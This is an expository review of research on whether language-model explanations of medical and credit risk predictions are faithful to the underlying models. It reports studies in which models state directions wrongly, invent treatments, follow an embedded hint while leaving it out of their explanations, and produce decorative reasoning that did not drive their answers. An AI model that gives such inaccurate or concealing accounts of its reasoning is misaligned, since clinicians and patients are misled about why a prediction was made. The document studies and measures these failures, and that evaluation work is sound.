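An explanation can rank the contributions correctly and still describe them wrongly. "Mainly due to smoking" would pass a check of the ranking, although smoking accounts for only 43% of the log-odds. Other wording is too vague to check. If one item "slightly" raised the score and another gave it a "minor" boost, readers can't tell which mattered more. Some researchers also count a value as correct if the text doesn't state it, so a vague text can score well.

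### Sending the text back for correction

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) uses these checks to repair the text. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) A language model writes a draft, a checking step lists the errors, and the model rewrites the draft. The checking and rewriting repeat until the check finds no errors or the process reaches the limit on rounds.

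The experiment started with 100 drafts, 20 from each of five datasets, including one on diabetes and one on stroke. Each draft described the four largest SHAP values behind one prediction. The check found errors in 30 drafts, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote. It was told only which items were wrong and whether the error was in the value, direction (sign) or rank. Six texts still had errors after one rewrite, and three after two. Rank accuracy rose from 90.5% to 99.0%, and sign accuracy from 95.8% to 100%. The starting drafts were the worst of four batches, so there was more room for improvement than usual.

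Exact instructions for fixing each error worked best for four of the five language models in the study. The exception was Claude, which still had 8 or 9 texts marked as faulty at the end, some of them wrongly. In one real failure, the draft listed the items in the right order but introduced the least important one with "most critically". Claude was told to reorder the sentences and change nothing else, and because they were already in order, it left the misleading phrase in place.

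Adding another language model to suggest ways to make the text flow better undid most of the gain. After two rewrites, 25 to 28 of the 100 texts had errors, and rank accuracy was lower than at the start. Some suggestions grouped similar items together, which changed their order. Others reversed an effect because it went against common sense.

Language models also made that mistake when no reviewer was involved. In a model that predicted exam results, having no family support raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the language model wrote that it lowered the chance. In a hospital, this mistake could hide a fault in the risk model. For example, a language model explaining the old pneumonia model might well write that asthma had raised a patient's risk of death, when the pneumonia model had in fact lowered it.

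### When the text sounds more medical

Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, gave the language model the patient's notes and a list of published clinical thresholds as well as the table. Their system predicts whether people in intensive care with acute heart failure will die in hospital. Adding information from SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of medical terms and the links between them, raised the AUROC from 0.71–0.74 to 0.74–0.77 across four types of model. To limit invented content, they used ordinary code to write the lists of contributions and measurements, and had the language model add an interpretation.

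A different language model then rated the explanations from 0 to 1. The written explanations averaged 0.807, and a plain text version of the SHAP values averaged 0.558. Nearly all the difference came from ratings of plausibility, usefulness and how easy the text was to understand. The ratings for faithfulness were almost equal, at 0.761 and 0.753.

Directly comparing the text with the SHAP values is more informative. Over 30 repeated runs, the items in the text accounted for 94.2% of the contributions it was supposed to cover, but the text gave the correct name, value and direction for only 71.8% of the required items. A smaller language model sometimes wrote that patients were receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two drugs that support the heart, when they weren't. Chandrasekaran and colleagues have not yet tested the explanations with clinicians.

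Clinicians' ratings may not settle whether a text is faithful. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four experienced hospital specialists compared pairs of written explanations for 50 cases. Their agreement on which text was more faithful was −0.06, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They could look up the patient's data, but the data don't show how the model used them.

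In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (August 2026), Zhu, Xie and colleagues reported a case in which medical quality and agreement with the model moved in opposite directions. They gave a language model an intensive-care patient's data and the risk of death predicted by an XGBoost model, but not the SHAP values, so it had to guess the reasons for the prediction. An agent that received only a score from PRE-Screen would have to do the same. One version wrote the explanation in a single step, while the other interpreted the data, applied clinical guidelines and considered possible diagnoses before writing.

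| Measure | Single step | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding in guidelines (0 to 1) | 0.143 | 0.762 |
| Plausibility (0 to 1) | 0.671 | 0.700 |
| Overlap with the model's top three SHAP inputs (0 to 1) | 0.171 | 0.077 |
| Direction consistent with the predicted risk | 92.9% | 78.6% |

The overlap is the number of inputs that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. Two lists of three inputs with one in common would score 0.2, so both versions did badly.

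The study is too small to show that guidelines make explanations less faithful. Zhu and colleagues generated explanations for 38 cases but could compare only 14 with SHAP, and the difference in direction amounts to two patients. Their language model had 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a larger one would probably write medically sounder explanations. But without the SHAP values, it would still be guessing which inputs mattered to this particular risk model, and the sounder medical content would make a wrong guess harder for a doctor to notice.

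### Credit for a test that never took place

Suppose nobody measured the invented patient's platelets. The developer fills in the missing value with 0.1, because 10% of the invented population has a raised count. The model multiplies this by the weight of 0.9 and adds 0.09 to the log-odds, giving a risk of 4.3%. The explanation then attributes 0.09 log-odds to platelets, compared with the healthy 60-year-old, although the patient never had the test, a problem called phantom attribution. A language model that reads "platelets: +0.09" in the table may well write that the patient's platelet count slightly raised the risk.

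Changing the reference can hide the problem. The population average is also 0.1, so compared with it, the missing platelet count gets no credit, even though the model still used a made-up value. If the developer instead fills the gap with 0, for a normal count, the missing count gets no credit compared with the healthy 60-year-old, but it gets −0.09 compared with the population average, which a language model could present as a reassuring test result.

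Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, measured phantom attribution in 307 people with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that sometimes leads to dementia. All of them had complete test results. Kamalov hid the results of every combination of four costly tests: an MRI scan, a PET scan for the protein amyloid, a spinal fluid analysis and a genetic test. A neural network then predicted whether each person would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Kamalov could then restore the hidden results and see how the prediction changed.

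The study's measure is the share of all credit, ignoring plus and minus signs, that goes to missing tests:

phantom share = Σ |contributions of missing tests| / Σ |all contributions|

For the invented patient, this is 0.09/2.89, or 3%. In the dementia study, phantom attribution made up 12% to 23% of the total on average, depending on how the model handled missing tests. With all four tests missing, it made up 28% to 45%. The lowest figures came from filling the gap with an average and adding a marker for "not measured", and the highest from multiple imputation, which estimates the missing result from the patient's other data. The choice of reference also mattered. When the developer filled gaps with averages, the phantom share was zero against an average reference but 17.8% against a sample of real participants.

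Missing tests got credit even in models that left them out altogether, because the predictions changed when a test was absent. This isn't always a mistake. Doctors choose whom to test, so a missing test can carry information about a patient. Kamalov's measure can't separate that information from the effect of made-up values. A faithful text could give the absence of a PET scan from the record as a reason for the higher score, but not the scan's result.

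Kamalov then had four language models write reports for doctors. Three were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The fourth was Claude Sonnet 5.5. Together they wrote 51,200 reports about only 40 of the 307 people, because each model wrote about each person under many combinations of missing tests and instructions.

The open-weight models acknowledged 48% of the missing tests when the prompt didn't say that any were missing, and 88% when it named them. Naming them also reduced the share of claims that cited a missing test as evidence from 2.1% to 0.09%. Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged 90% without being told. Results were similar in reports on 60 other people whose tests really were missing.

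As a side effect of naming the missing tests, the smaller models sometimes reported that a test was missing when it wasn't, most often when nothing was missing. Across all types of instruction, this happened in 3.0% of the reports from open-weight models on people with complete data. A template with a field for missing tests, which the model could fill in with "none", eliminated the error.

Kamalov also found that the odds of citing a missing test doubled with each unit of phantom attribution in the table. A unit here is the whole range from 0% to 100%, so going from 12% to 23% would raise the odds by only about 8%. Kamalov argues that developers must reduce phantom attribution before a language model can write faithful reports, but naming the missing tests in the prompt does far more to keep them from appearing as evidence.

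### Whether the missing test would matter

A doctor who learns that a test is missing will want to know whether to order it, but the table of contributions doesn't show how the result would change the model's prediction. The language models often gave an answer anyway. Kamalov counted an answer as correct if it accurately stated whether putting back the real result would change the predicted probability by at least 10 percentage points.

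| Instructions | Open-weight models | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about missing tests | 39% | 17% |
| Missing tests named | 27% | 6% |
| Fixed template | 41% | 82% |
| Template and verification | 69% | 99.9% |

The open-weight models overstated how often a missing test would change the prediction. Across all four types of instruction, they wrote that it would in 71% of their answers, but restoring the real result changed the prediction in only 26% of all the cases they answered. Sonnet 5.5 made the opposite error and usually wrote that the test wouldn't matter. With a prompt that named the missing tests but gave no template, Sonnet 5.5 also tended to sound more confident when the prediction was less certain.

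Always answering "no, the test won't change the prediction" would have been right in about 74% of the open-weight cases, compared with the 69% these models reached with verification. But that answer would have been wrong for every patient whose prediction the test would have changed, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of whether the advice is useful.

The 99.9% should also be read with care, because the verification program knew the real test result, compared each claim with it, and sent wrong claims back with the reason. A clinic can't do this for a test that nobody has done, but it can run the model on each possible result. For the invented patient without a platelet count, the risk is 4.3% now, and it would be 3.9% with a normal count and 9.1% with a raised one. An ordinary program can put those numbers into a sentence. Kamalov similarly recommends taking such statements from runs of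 the model or leaving them out.

The invented patient also shows why the 10-point cut-off wouldn't suit every clinic. A raised platelet count would add less than 5 points to the risk, so the test would make no difference by Kamalov's rule. But a raised count would take the patient over the 5% threshold and lead to a scan.

### Why verification missed errors of direction

Verification helped much less with claims about whether an item had raised or lowered the risk. In a physician-confirmed annotation of 50 open-weight reports, 27 contained at least one claim that got the direction wrong or misstated a fact about the patient, such as their sex. The automatic checker had flagged none of the 27.

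The problem was that the checker missed most of the claims, not that it compared them wrongly with the table. In a larger sample of reports, it picked out 120 claims about direction or rank, while a language model acting as judge found 8,615 about direction alone. Reports often gave the direction in a heading such as "factors increasing risk" and listed the factors underneath, and the checker couldn't connect the two.

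According to the judge, the open-weight models got 86% to 88% of directions right under all four types of instruction, with or without verification. Verification reduced the share of reports with at least one direction error from 57% to 42%, but mainly because verified reports were shorter and made fewer claims. The choice of language model mattered far more. With the template, the 3-billion-parameter model got 74% of directions right and the 14-billion-parameter model got 92%. Sonnet 5.5 made two errors in 4,228 claims across all instructions.

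The judges that gave that near-perfect score were also Claude models, and the physician confirmed annotations drafted by one of them rather than annotating from scratch. An independent check would be useful, but the gap between the small models and Sonnet 5.5 is probably too large for the judges' bias to explain.

These results also cast some doubt on the fall from 30 faulty texts to 3 in He and Martens' experiment. The same language model guided the rewriting and counted the remaining errors. He and Martens closely examined the texts that failed the check, but they did not examine every text that passed. Their texts described only four items each, in order of importance, so the claims were easier to extract than those in the dementia reports. Still, the count of 3 is reliable only if the model missed very few errors.

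The finished text needs to be checked even when the instructions are strict. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, gave a model with 2.7 billion parameters the four main reasons for a credit score and the direction of each. In the case they audited, the model reversed three of the four directions, even though the prompt had stated them correctly. One case with a very small model can't show how often this happens. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* recommends recording which SHAP values and thresholds lie behind each sentence, which would make such errors easier to trace.

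A larger language model would avoid most of these mistakes, but a hospital may not be allowed to send patient records to an outside company. For this reason, Kamalov originally planned to use only open-weight models, and added Sonnet 5.5 under an agreement that its provider would not store the data. A hospital limited to a small model could use ordinary code to write the sentences about value, direction and rank, as NEURON does for its lists. The text would be duller, but the directions it gives would match the table.

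### Errors that affect some groups more than others

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (November 2026), Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens tested whether written explanations are equally accurate for different social groups. The study covers credit, employment and education, not medicine. Five language models explained unfavourable decisions about 400 people, using the three largest SHAP values in each case.

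| Language model | Value | Direction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

In 86% of direction errors, the language model had information that the decision was unfavourable and presented something that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for it. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these statements plausible falsehoods.

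Such errors can affect one group more than another even if the language model doesn't use group membership. In the employment data, having one to five years of experience always counted in favour of promotion, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 texts, apparently reflecting an assumption that more experience is better. Women were twice as likely as men to have one to five years of experience. As a result, GPT-4o mini gave the right direction for the most important input for 37% of women and 70% of men. The study found 19 significant disparities in accuracy, none of them in Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1.

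Other disparities appeared when the prompt included personal characteristics that the prediction hadn't used. GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 28% of its texts about students in poor health, and in 2% of those about other students. In nearly half of these mentions, it claimed that health had affected the outcome, despite a statement in the prompt that it hadn't. Withholding the characteristics removed most disparities of this kind, but not those caused by errors about other inputs.

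Claude Sonnet 4.6 also treated groups differently, despite its accuracy. When it explained law school rejections, 38% of its texts about non-white applicants included a statement that race and gender had played no role, compared with 12% of those about white applicants. Under a strict word limit, this left less room for the explanation. Texts about non-white applicants mentioned 15% of the less important inputs when the prompt disclosed race, and 28% when it didn't.

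Similar errors could occur in explanations of a lung cancer score. A language model that attributes every high score to smoking might present "never smoked" as a reason for the risk, and this would happen more often in groups where few people smoke. Withholding personal characteristics is also harder in medicine, because many cancer models use age and sex, and a faithful explanation has to mention them. A hospital would therefore need to measure value, direction and rank accuracy separately for each group of patients.

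## When a language model makes the prediction and explains itself

In some systems, a language model reads the patient's record, predicts the risk and gives reasons for its prediction, which researchers call a self-explanation. PRE-Screen avoids this by having the language model call a separate risk model. When a language model only describes SHAP values, a program can compare the text with the table of values, but a self-explanation comes with no table or separate calculation to compare it with.

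Suppose a language model read the invented patient's record and wrote that the risk of lung cancer was high because of smoking and COPD. The doctor could confirm that both were in the record, but could not tell from the explanation whether the raised platelets had affected the prediction more.

### Why the stated reasons can differ from what drove the answer

A language model produces text one word or piece of a word at a time, computing each from all the text before it. If it states the risk before the reasons, the stated reasons can't have influenced the risk. The model can produce a sensible explanation from the patient's record, the risk it has just given and the medical information it learned in training, whatever determined the risk. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the model has no extra information about how it made the prediction, so the explanation is unlikely to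 come from real introspection.

If the model writes its reasons before its prediction, they become part of the text it uses to compute the risk and can influence the result. But that text also includes the patient's record, and the model may respond to something in the record that the reasons leave out.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) showed that a language model's explanation can omit something that influenced its answer. The researchers gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 multiple-choice questions from medical exams and added a hint that a wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half of them. Health records can contain hints too. If a referral letter includes the words "suspected lung cancer",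 a language model might predict a higher risk because of those words but attribute the increase to smoking.

Written reasons can also distort a score. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked two language models whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital, and took the probability each model gave its answer as the risk. Without written reasons, the models' confidence ranged from 50% to 100%. When they wrote reasons first, their confidence clustered near 100%, and the larger model was at least 99.98% confident about every patient. In 72% of cases its reasoning ended with a verdict, such as that the patient was likely to die, and the answer repeated it. The reasoning did drive the answer, but the resulting score was useless for ranking patients by risk.

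### How TrajOnco reads a record

In *TrajOnco* (April 2026), Zeng, Kim and colleagues describe a system that predicts 15 cancers from US health records. It uses GPT-4.1-mini without any training on cancer prediction, and only the name of the cancer changes in the instructions. It works as follows:

1. A program turns the diagnoses, test results, drugs and procedures into text in date order, and cuts the text into chunks of up to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).
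2. A worker agent, which is GPT-4.1-mini with its own instructions, reads the oldest chunk. It writes a summary, lists events that may bear on the cancer, and rates the risk as low, moderate or high.
3. The next worker reads the next chunk, the previous worker's output and the last ten events in a shared memory. It updates the summary and the rating, and adds any new events to the memory with their dates. This repeats until the record ends.
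4. A manager agent reads the last worker's output and the whole memory. It returns a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of a diagnosis at one year, a rationale and a final list of events.

Zeng and colleagues added the memory because important early events tended to drop out of the summary as it passed from worker to worker. For one patient, a worker raised the risk to moderate after reading a 2012 entry about smoking. A later worker raised it to high when several lung nodules and mild COPD appeared in 2016.

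For each cancer, the test group had 500 people who were later diagnosed with it and 500 who were not, matched by sex and ten-year age group. TrajOnco's AUROC ranged from 0.64 for colorectal cancer to 0.80, with the highest scores for liver and lung cancer. In a direct comparison on lung cancer, TrajOnco scored 0.785, compared with 0.765 for a single language model that read the whole record at once and 0.796 for an XGBoost model developed on about 337,000 other patients. Matching removes most of the help a model gets from age. In an unmatched group with 250 controls for every case, TrajOnco's AUROC for lung cancer was 0.871.

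### What the evaluation of TrajOnco tested

GPT-5 compared TrajOnco's summaries for lung cancer patients with those of the single language model. It rated TrajOnco's reasoning about changes over time better in 68% of cases and the single model's better in 23%. The prompt included the patient's true diagnosis and instructions to judge clinical quality, so the comparison tests the summaries' plausibility.

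Two annotators, one of them a doctor, also checked 113 events from 30 patients against the records and judged 102 correct (90%). Five errors were about timing, such as describing an old finding as new. The other six were unsupported interpretations, such as calling a glucose test "fasting" when this wasn't in the record. Zeng and colleagues call this a fidelity check, but it only measures how well the events match the record. They didn't remove cited events to see whether the score changed, so they haven't tested whether the explanations are faithful to the model.

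TrajOnco's design would make part of that test easy. The manager never receives the original record, so a researcher could delete an event from the memory and the summary and run the manager again. It would be harder to find out why the workers kept some events and dropped others. The manager also receives the last worker's rating of low, moderate or high, and might base its score mostly on that rating while citing the events.

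The amount of text in a patient's record could also influence the prediction, though a rationale is unlikely to mention it. Records of people who later had cancer typically covered 4 to 5.5 years, compared with 2.3 to 3 years for the controls. When Zeng and colleagues compared patients who had visited the doctor about equally often, the AUROC for lung cancer stayed between 0.78 and 0.80, so the amount of text probably isn't the main source of the model's accuracy for that cancer.

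### Removing the reasons a model cites

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (September 2026), Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi ran a removal test on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They used six models: GPT-4o mini, two models specialised in medicine (MedGemma and OpenBioLLM), and versions of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.5. Each model answered the question and named the clinical concepts behind its answer, usually five. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question, asked again, and calculated

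causal share = cited concepts whose removal changed the answer / all cited concepts

The average share of concepts was 23.3%. It was 31.8% for anatomy, 31.1% for treatments, 26.1% for diagnostic concepts, 21.2% for pathology and 19.2% for symptoms.

Correctness and consistency, the usual signs of a reliable answer, went with a lower causal share. The share was 21% for correct answers and 40% for wrong ones. It also tended to fall as a model's answers became more consistent over ten runs (correlation −0.47). Pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 9%. Bolla and colleagues suspect that models often reach a familiar answer by a shortcut and then write a justification that fits it.

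At least part of this pattern would appear even if every explanation were faithful. The invented logistic model uses exactly four inputs, so a list of all four is a perfectly faithful explanation. Its "answer" here is whether to offer a scan at the 5% threshold. For the invented 70-year-old at 9.1%, removing any one of smoking, platelets or age changes the answer, but removing COPD doesn't, so the causal share is 75%. A 90-year-old with the same three risk factors has a risk of 28.9%, and only removing age brings it below 5%. The causal share falls to 25% because this patient is further from the threshold, even though the explanation is just as faithful.

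Easy exam questions are probably like the case of the 90-year-old, where several clues point to the same answer. Models tend to answer such questions correctly and consistently, and deleting any one clue doesn't change the answer. On hard questions, a model may change its answer even when the question hasn't been edited, and the test counts some of those changes as evidence that a concept mattered. In the paper's worked example, the supposedly causal concepts include DiGeorge syndrome, which is the model's own diagnosis and doesn't appear in the question as printed, so there was nothing to delete.

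The 9% overlap between models is also weak evidence. When the same model answered the same question twice, its two lists overlapped by only 3% to 14%, perhaps because it worded the concepts differently each time.

Still, accuracy and agreement can't validate an explanation, and other removal tests also found little effect on answers. Afolabi and colleagues blanked out the part of the question that each reasoning step quoted, and about 10% of these removals changed the answer. Removals were more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one, but each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers.

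In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed details in the text given to models, such as "acute" to "chronic" or "reports fever" to "does not report fever". Across 11 models that anyone can download, the written reasoning failed to mention the change and the answer stayed the same 72.9% of the time. Two clinicians found that the unchanged answer was still defensible after 98.5% of the changes they reviewed, but the reasoning could still be wrong. For example, when asked how to prevent chronic mountain sickness, one model wrote about the acute form. Accuracy also barely changed when the researchers damaged the written reasoning and had the models continue from it.

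Xu and colleagues call such reasoning decorative, meaning that the answer doesn't depend on it. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes what the answer did depend on, and their tests show only that the reasoning is decorative. Not all medical reasoning is decorative, however. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) reports that altering one attribute in the stated reasoning of two models that read medical images changed 32.5% and 46.0% of their previously correct answers.

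### Predicting the model's answer for a similar patient

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (February 2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues start from a different idea, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. The observer is another language model. It sees a patient and the first model's answer, then predicts the first model's answer for a second patient who differs in one or two features. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it.

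Observers often predict correctly without any explanation, so the researchers measure how much of the remaining error the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 6/20, or 30%.

Researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases, with five observers. The pairs came from real data on heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer and four non-medical subjects. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11% to 37%. The average gain by subject ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

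Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In the breast cancer data, explanations were 1.83 times as likely to do this when only one of the two patients had received radiotherapy. The tumour's grade influenced the models' answers most, but a difference in grade didn't make explanations more misleading.

Any sensible explanation might also help an observer, regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer (for example, Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5).

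| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were consistently better, which suggests that they contain some information about the model that wrote them. But the substitutes provided about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from general knowledge that the models share, such as which facts usually point to heart disease.

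### How both findings can hold

Bolla and colleagues asked whether each cited concept could change one answer by itself, while Mayne and colleagues asked whether the whole explanation helped predict other answers. For the invented 90-year-old, removing smoking alone leaves a risk of 7.6%, and removing the raised platelets alone leaves 14.2%. Neither removal changes the decision about the scan, so both factors would count as non-causal in the removal test. With both removed, the risk is 3.2% and the clinic wouldn't offer a scan. An observer who had read that both mattered would be more likely to predict this.

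A real system shows the same combination. In *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records*, Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to predict complications and treatment results in children with diabetes. Their system, Cedar, lists the values from the patient's record that support each prediction. In 110 audited cases, removing a single cited value changed the predicted probability by at least 10 percentage points only 5% to 8% of the time. But removing the ten most important values together changed it by 32 points on average, compared with 6.5 points for ten random values.

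When only the values Cedar cited were left in the record, the probability changed by an average of only 5 points. But Cedar cited more than 25 values per case, and a list that long can include nearly everything the prediction depends on without showing which values mattered most.

The positive result also holds only on average. Even with the best models' explanations, nearly two-thirds of the observers' errors remained. Each patient in that study was described by a short list of features, whereas TrajOnco's records contain years of entries. Nobody has shown that TrajOnco's rationales would help an observer predict its scores.

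### Training models to explain themselves better

*Self-Interpretability* (2025) tested whether language models can report the weights behind their own decisions. The researchers had GPT-4o choose between options many times, estimated the weight it gave to each attribute with logistic regression, and asked it to state those weights. The correlation between the stated and estimated weights was 0.46. After GPT-4o was trained on other decisions, the correlation rose to 0.71.

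In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what researchers had measured inside them, including how much particular words in the input affected the output. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. This is evidence that a language model has some special access to its own workings.

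Two newer proposals build tests of faithfulness into training. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a model for mentioning the factors that change its decision and leaving out those that don't. *Self-CTRL* (2026) scores an explanation by how well it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour.

Such training can backfire. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from models without this training did not help observers predict the models' behaviour, although they did in Mayne and colleagues' study. Explanations from trained models helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong. The researchers suggest that the two studies may disagree because they used different tasks.

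In medicine, Jang and colleagues trained a small model to write the case for survival and the case for death, then predict the outcome without first writing a verdict. Its average calibration error was 0.038, compared with 0.219 for the most accurate earlier method based on language models. The researchers then erased measurements the model had cited in favour of its predicted outcome. This changed the predictions far more than erasing the same number of measurements at random, which is good evidence that the model used the measurements it cited. When they erased all the measurements cited for the predicted outcome, the new predictions matched the original ones less often than chance, presumably because most of the remaining evidence favoured the other outcome.

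All these medical tests change the text and observe the model's output, without examining how the model computes it. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no clinical study that compared a model's stated reasoning with its internal computations.

### What a doctor can infer from the rationale

A doctor can treat a rationale as a list of entries to look up in the patient's record. Most of them will be there, as only 4 of the 70,246 values that Cedar cited failed to match. Interpretations and dates need more care than numbers, as TrajOnco's error rate of about 10% shows.

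A doctor shouldn't take a convincing rationale as evidence that the prediction is right. Two specialists read Cedar's evidence and reasoning for 63 cases without seeing its predictions, and each named the outcome they thought the material supported. Their answers matched Cedar's prediction in 92% and 89% of cases. The cases were deliberately chosen to include many errors. Cedar was wrong in 31 of them, and in 29 of those 31 at least one specialist made the same mistake. The specialists saw only the evidence Cedar had selected, so a doctor with the whole record might do better.

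A rationale also doesn't show how much each reason affected the score, or whether anything it omits did. If a language model's rationale for the invented patient mentions the raised platelets, the doctor has a good reason to check the count and repeat the test. The platelets may still have affected the score if the rationale omits them, and the doctor should repeat the test anyway.

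## Checking the explanation against the model

A hospital can check its explanations before releasing them by running the model on altered records. Most of the tests require only this, so they work even if the supplier keeps the model's formula secret.

The testers should first write down the model version, the scale, the reference and the exact wording that doctors or patients will read. They also need a set of test patients, most of them chosen at random. If the explanations for 300 random patients all pass a test, the true failure rate is probably below 1%. The set should include extra patients who are close to the action threshold, lack a test result or belong to a small group, because an average can hide failures among them.

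### Removing the cited inputs, then keeping only those

The removal test sets the inputs that an explanation cites to their reference values and runs the model again. If those inputs drove the score, it should fall a long way. The invented patient has a predicted five-year lung cancer risk of 9.1%, and the reference is the healthy 60-year-old. Removing smoking and raised platelets lowers the predicted risk to 0.8%.

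Testers should pass an explanation only if removing the inputs it cites lowers the predicted risk more than removing random sets of the same size does. A large fall alone isn't enough, because removing even age and COPD, the two inputs that contribute least, lowers the risk a lot, to 2.9%. Removing two of the four inputs lowers it to 1.7% on average.

The keep-only test instead keeps the cited inputs, sets all the others to their reference values, and checks whether the score stays about the same. Keeping only smoking and platelets gives the invented patient a risk of 2.9%, so those two reasons don't account for the 9.1%, or even for the offer of a scan, which requires a risk above 5%. Keeping age as well gives a risk of 5.7%, so the three reasons together are enough to explain the offer.

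Either test can mislead when inputs overlap. The invented variation adds 1.6 to the log-odds for either a smoking code or a prescription for nicotine patches. Suppose a patient has both, and one explanation cites only the smoking code while another cites only the platelets.

| Cited input | Risk with it removed | Risk with only it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking code | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| Raised platelets | 3.9% | 0.6% |

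The removal test ranks the platelets above the smoking code, because the patches still add the 1.6 after the code is removed. The keep-only test ranks the smoking code higher, because keeping only the code gives a risk of 1.2%, which is closer to 9.1% than the risk from keeping only the platelets. Treating the code and the prescription as one item solves this particular problem, since removing both lowers the risk to 2.0%.

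Like SHAP, both tests run the model on records that no real patient would have. Developers can avoid this by retraining the model without the cited inputs, but then they are testing a different model from the one that produced the score.

### Matching the test to the statement

Such conflicts are common enough to have a literature of their own. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, analysed eight published criteria. Some are versions of the removal test and some of the keep-only test. Others check whether the contributions predict how the score changes, for example by calculating

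infidelity = average of (sum of the changed inputs' contributions − actual change in the score)²

over many altered records. The paper proves that removal, keep-only and infidelity can each rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

Shanklin and colleagues think the choice of test should depend on how people will use the explanation, and they don't treat one criterion as right and the others as wrong. Their reason is that a faithful explanation must be accurate about the model, but a bare list of inputs could mean either that the score depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. They examine a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for telling people why they were refused credit. The method lists the factors with the largest contributions, measured against an approved applicant. They find that the setting justifies some of the choices behind this ranking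 and leaves others open.

For a cancer score, the wording of the explanation usually determines which test to use. "Without the smoking entry, your score would be 2.0%" should be checked with the removal test, and "Smoking, raised platelets and your age are enough to put you above 5%" with the keep-only test. If the letter gives a number for each input, the testers should check what readers will think that number predicts. Developers could still pick whichever test their explanation passes, so they should choose the test before seeing any results.

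### A straight line that predicts a negative risk

Suppose a program explains the invented patient's score by fitting a straight line to the model at the patient's point, as LIME nearly does if it considers only very similar records. At a risk of p, the risk rises at a rate of p(1 − p) per unit of log-odds, here 0.091 × 0.909 = 0.083. Smoking adds 1.6 units, so the slope for smoking is 13.3 percentage points.

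| Input removed | Risk predicted by the line | Risk returned by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | −4.1% | 2.0% |
| Raised platelets | 1.7% | 3.9% |
| Age 70 to 60 | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| COPD | 4.97% | 5.7% |

This explanation gets the direction and rank of every input right, so it would pass a check of those alone. But its numbers don't match the model's, because the curve of risk against log-odds flattens as the risk falls, while the line keeps falling at the same rate.

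A risk of −4.1% is obviously wrong. The error for COPD is smaller but easier to miss. Without the COPD code, the model would still put the patient above the 5% threshold, but the line puts the patient just below it, so a doctor might wrongly think that the scan depends on the code.

Fitting the line on the log-odds scale solves the problem here, because the invented model is a straight line on that scale. Removing smoking then lowers the log-odds from −2.3 to −3.9, which gives the correct risk of 2.0%.

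SHAP values would fail the same comparison because they aren't meant to predict the effect of removing an input. For example, subtracting smoking's 3.5 points from 9.1% gives 5.6%, which is on the wrong side of the threshold.

### Small changes, new seeds and new references

The stability test changes the record in ways that shouldn't matter, such as varying a blood test result by its usual measurement error, and generates a new explanation of the score. An explanation fails if the score barely changes but the leading reasons are different.

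If the score changes along with the explanation, the model may be at fault. For example, if the invented patient's platelet count falls just below the cut-off for a raised count, the platelets' contribution disappears, as it should. The doctor needs to know that the score depends on a borderline result.

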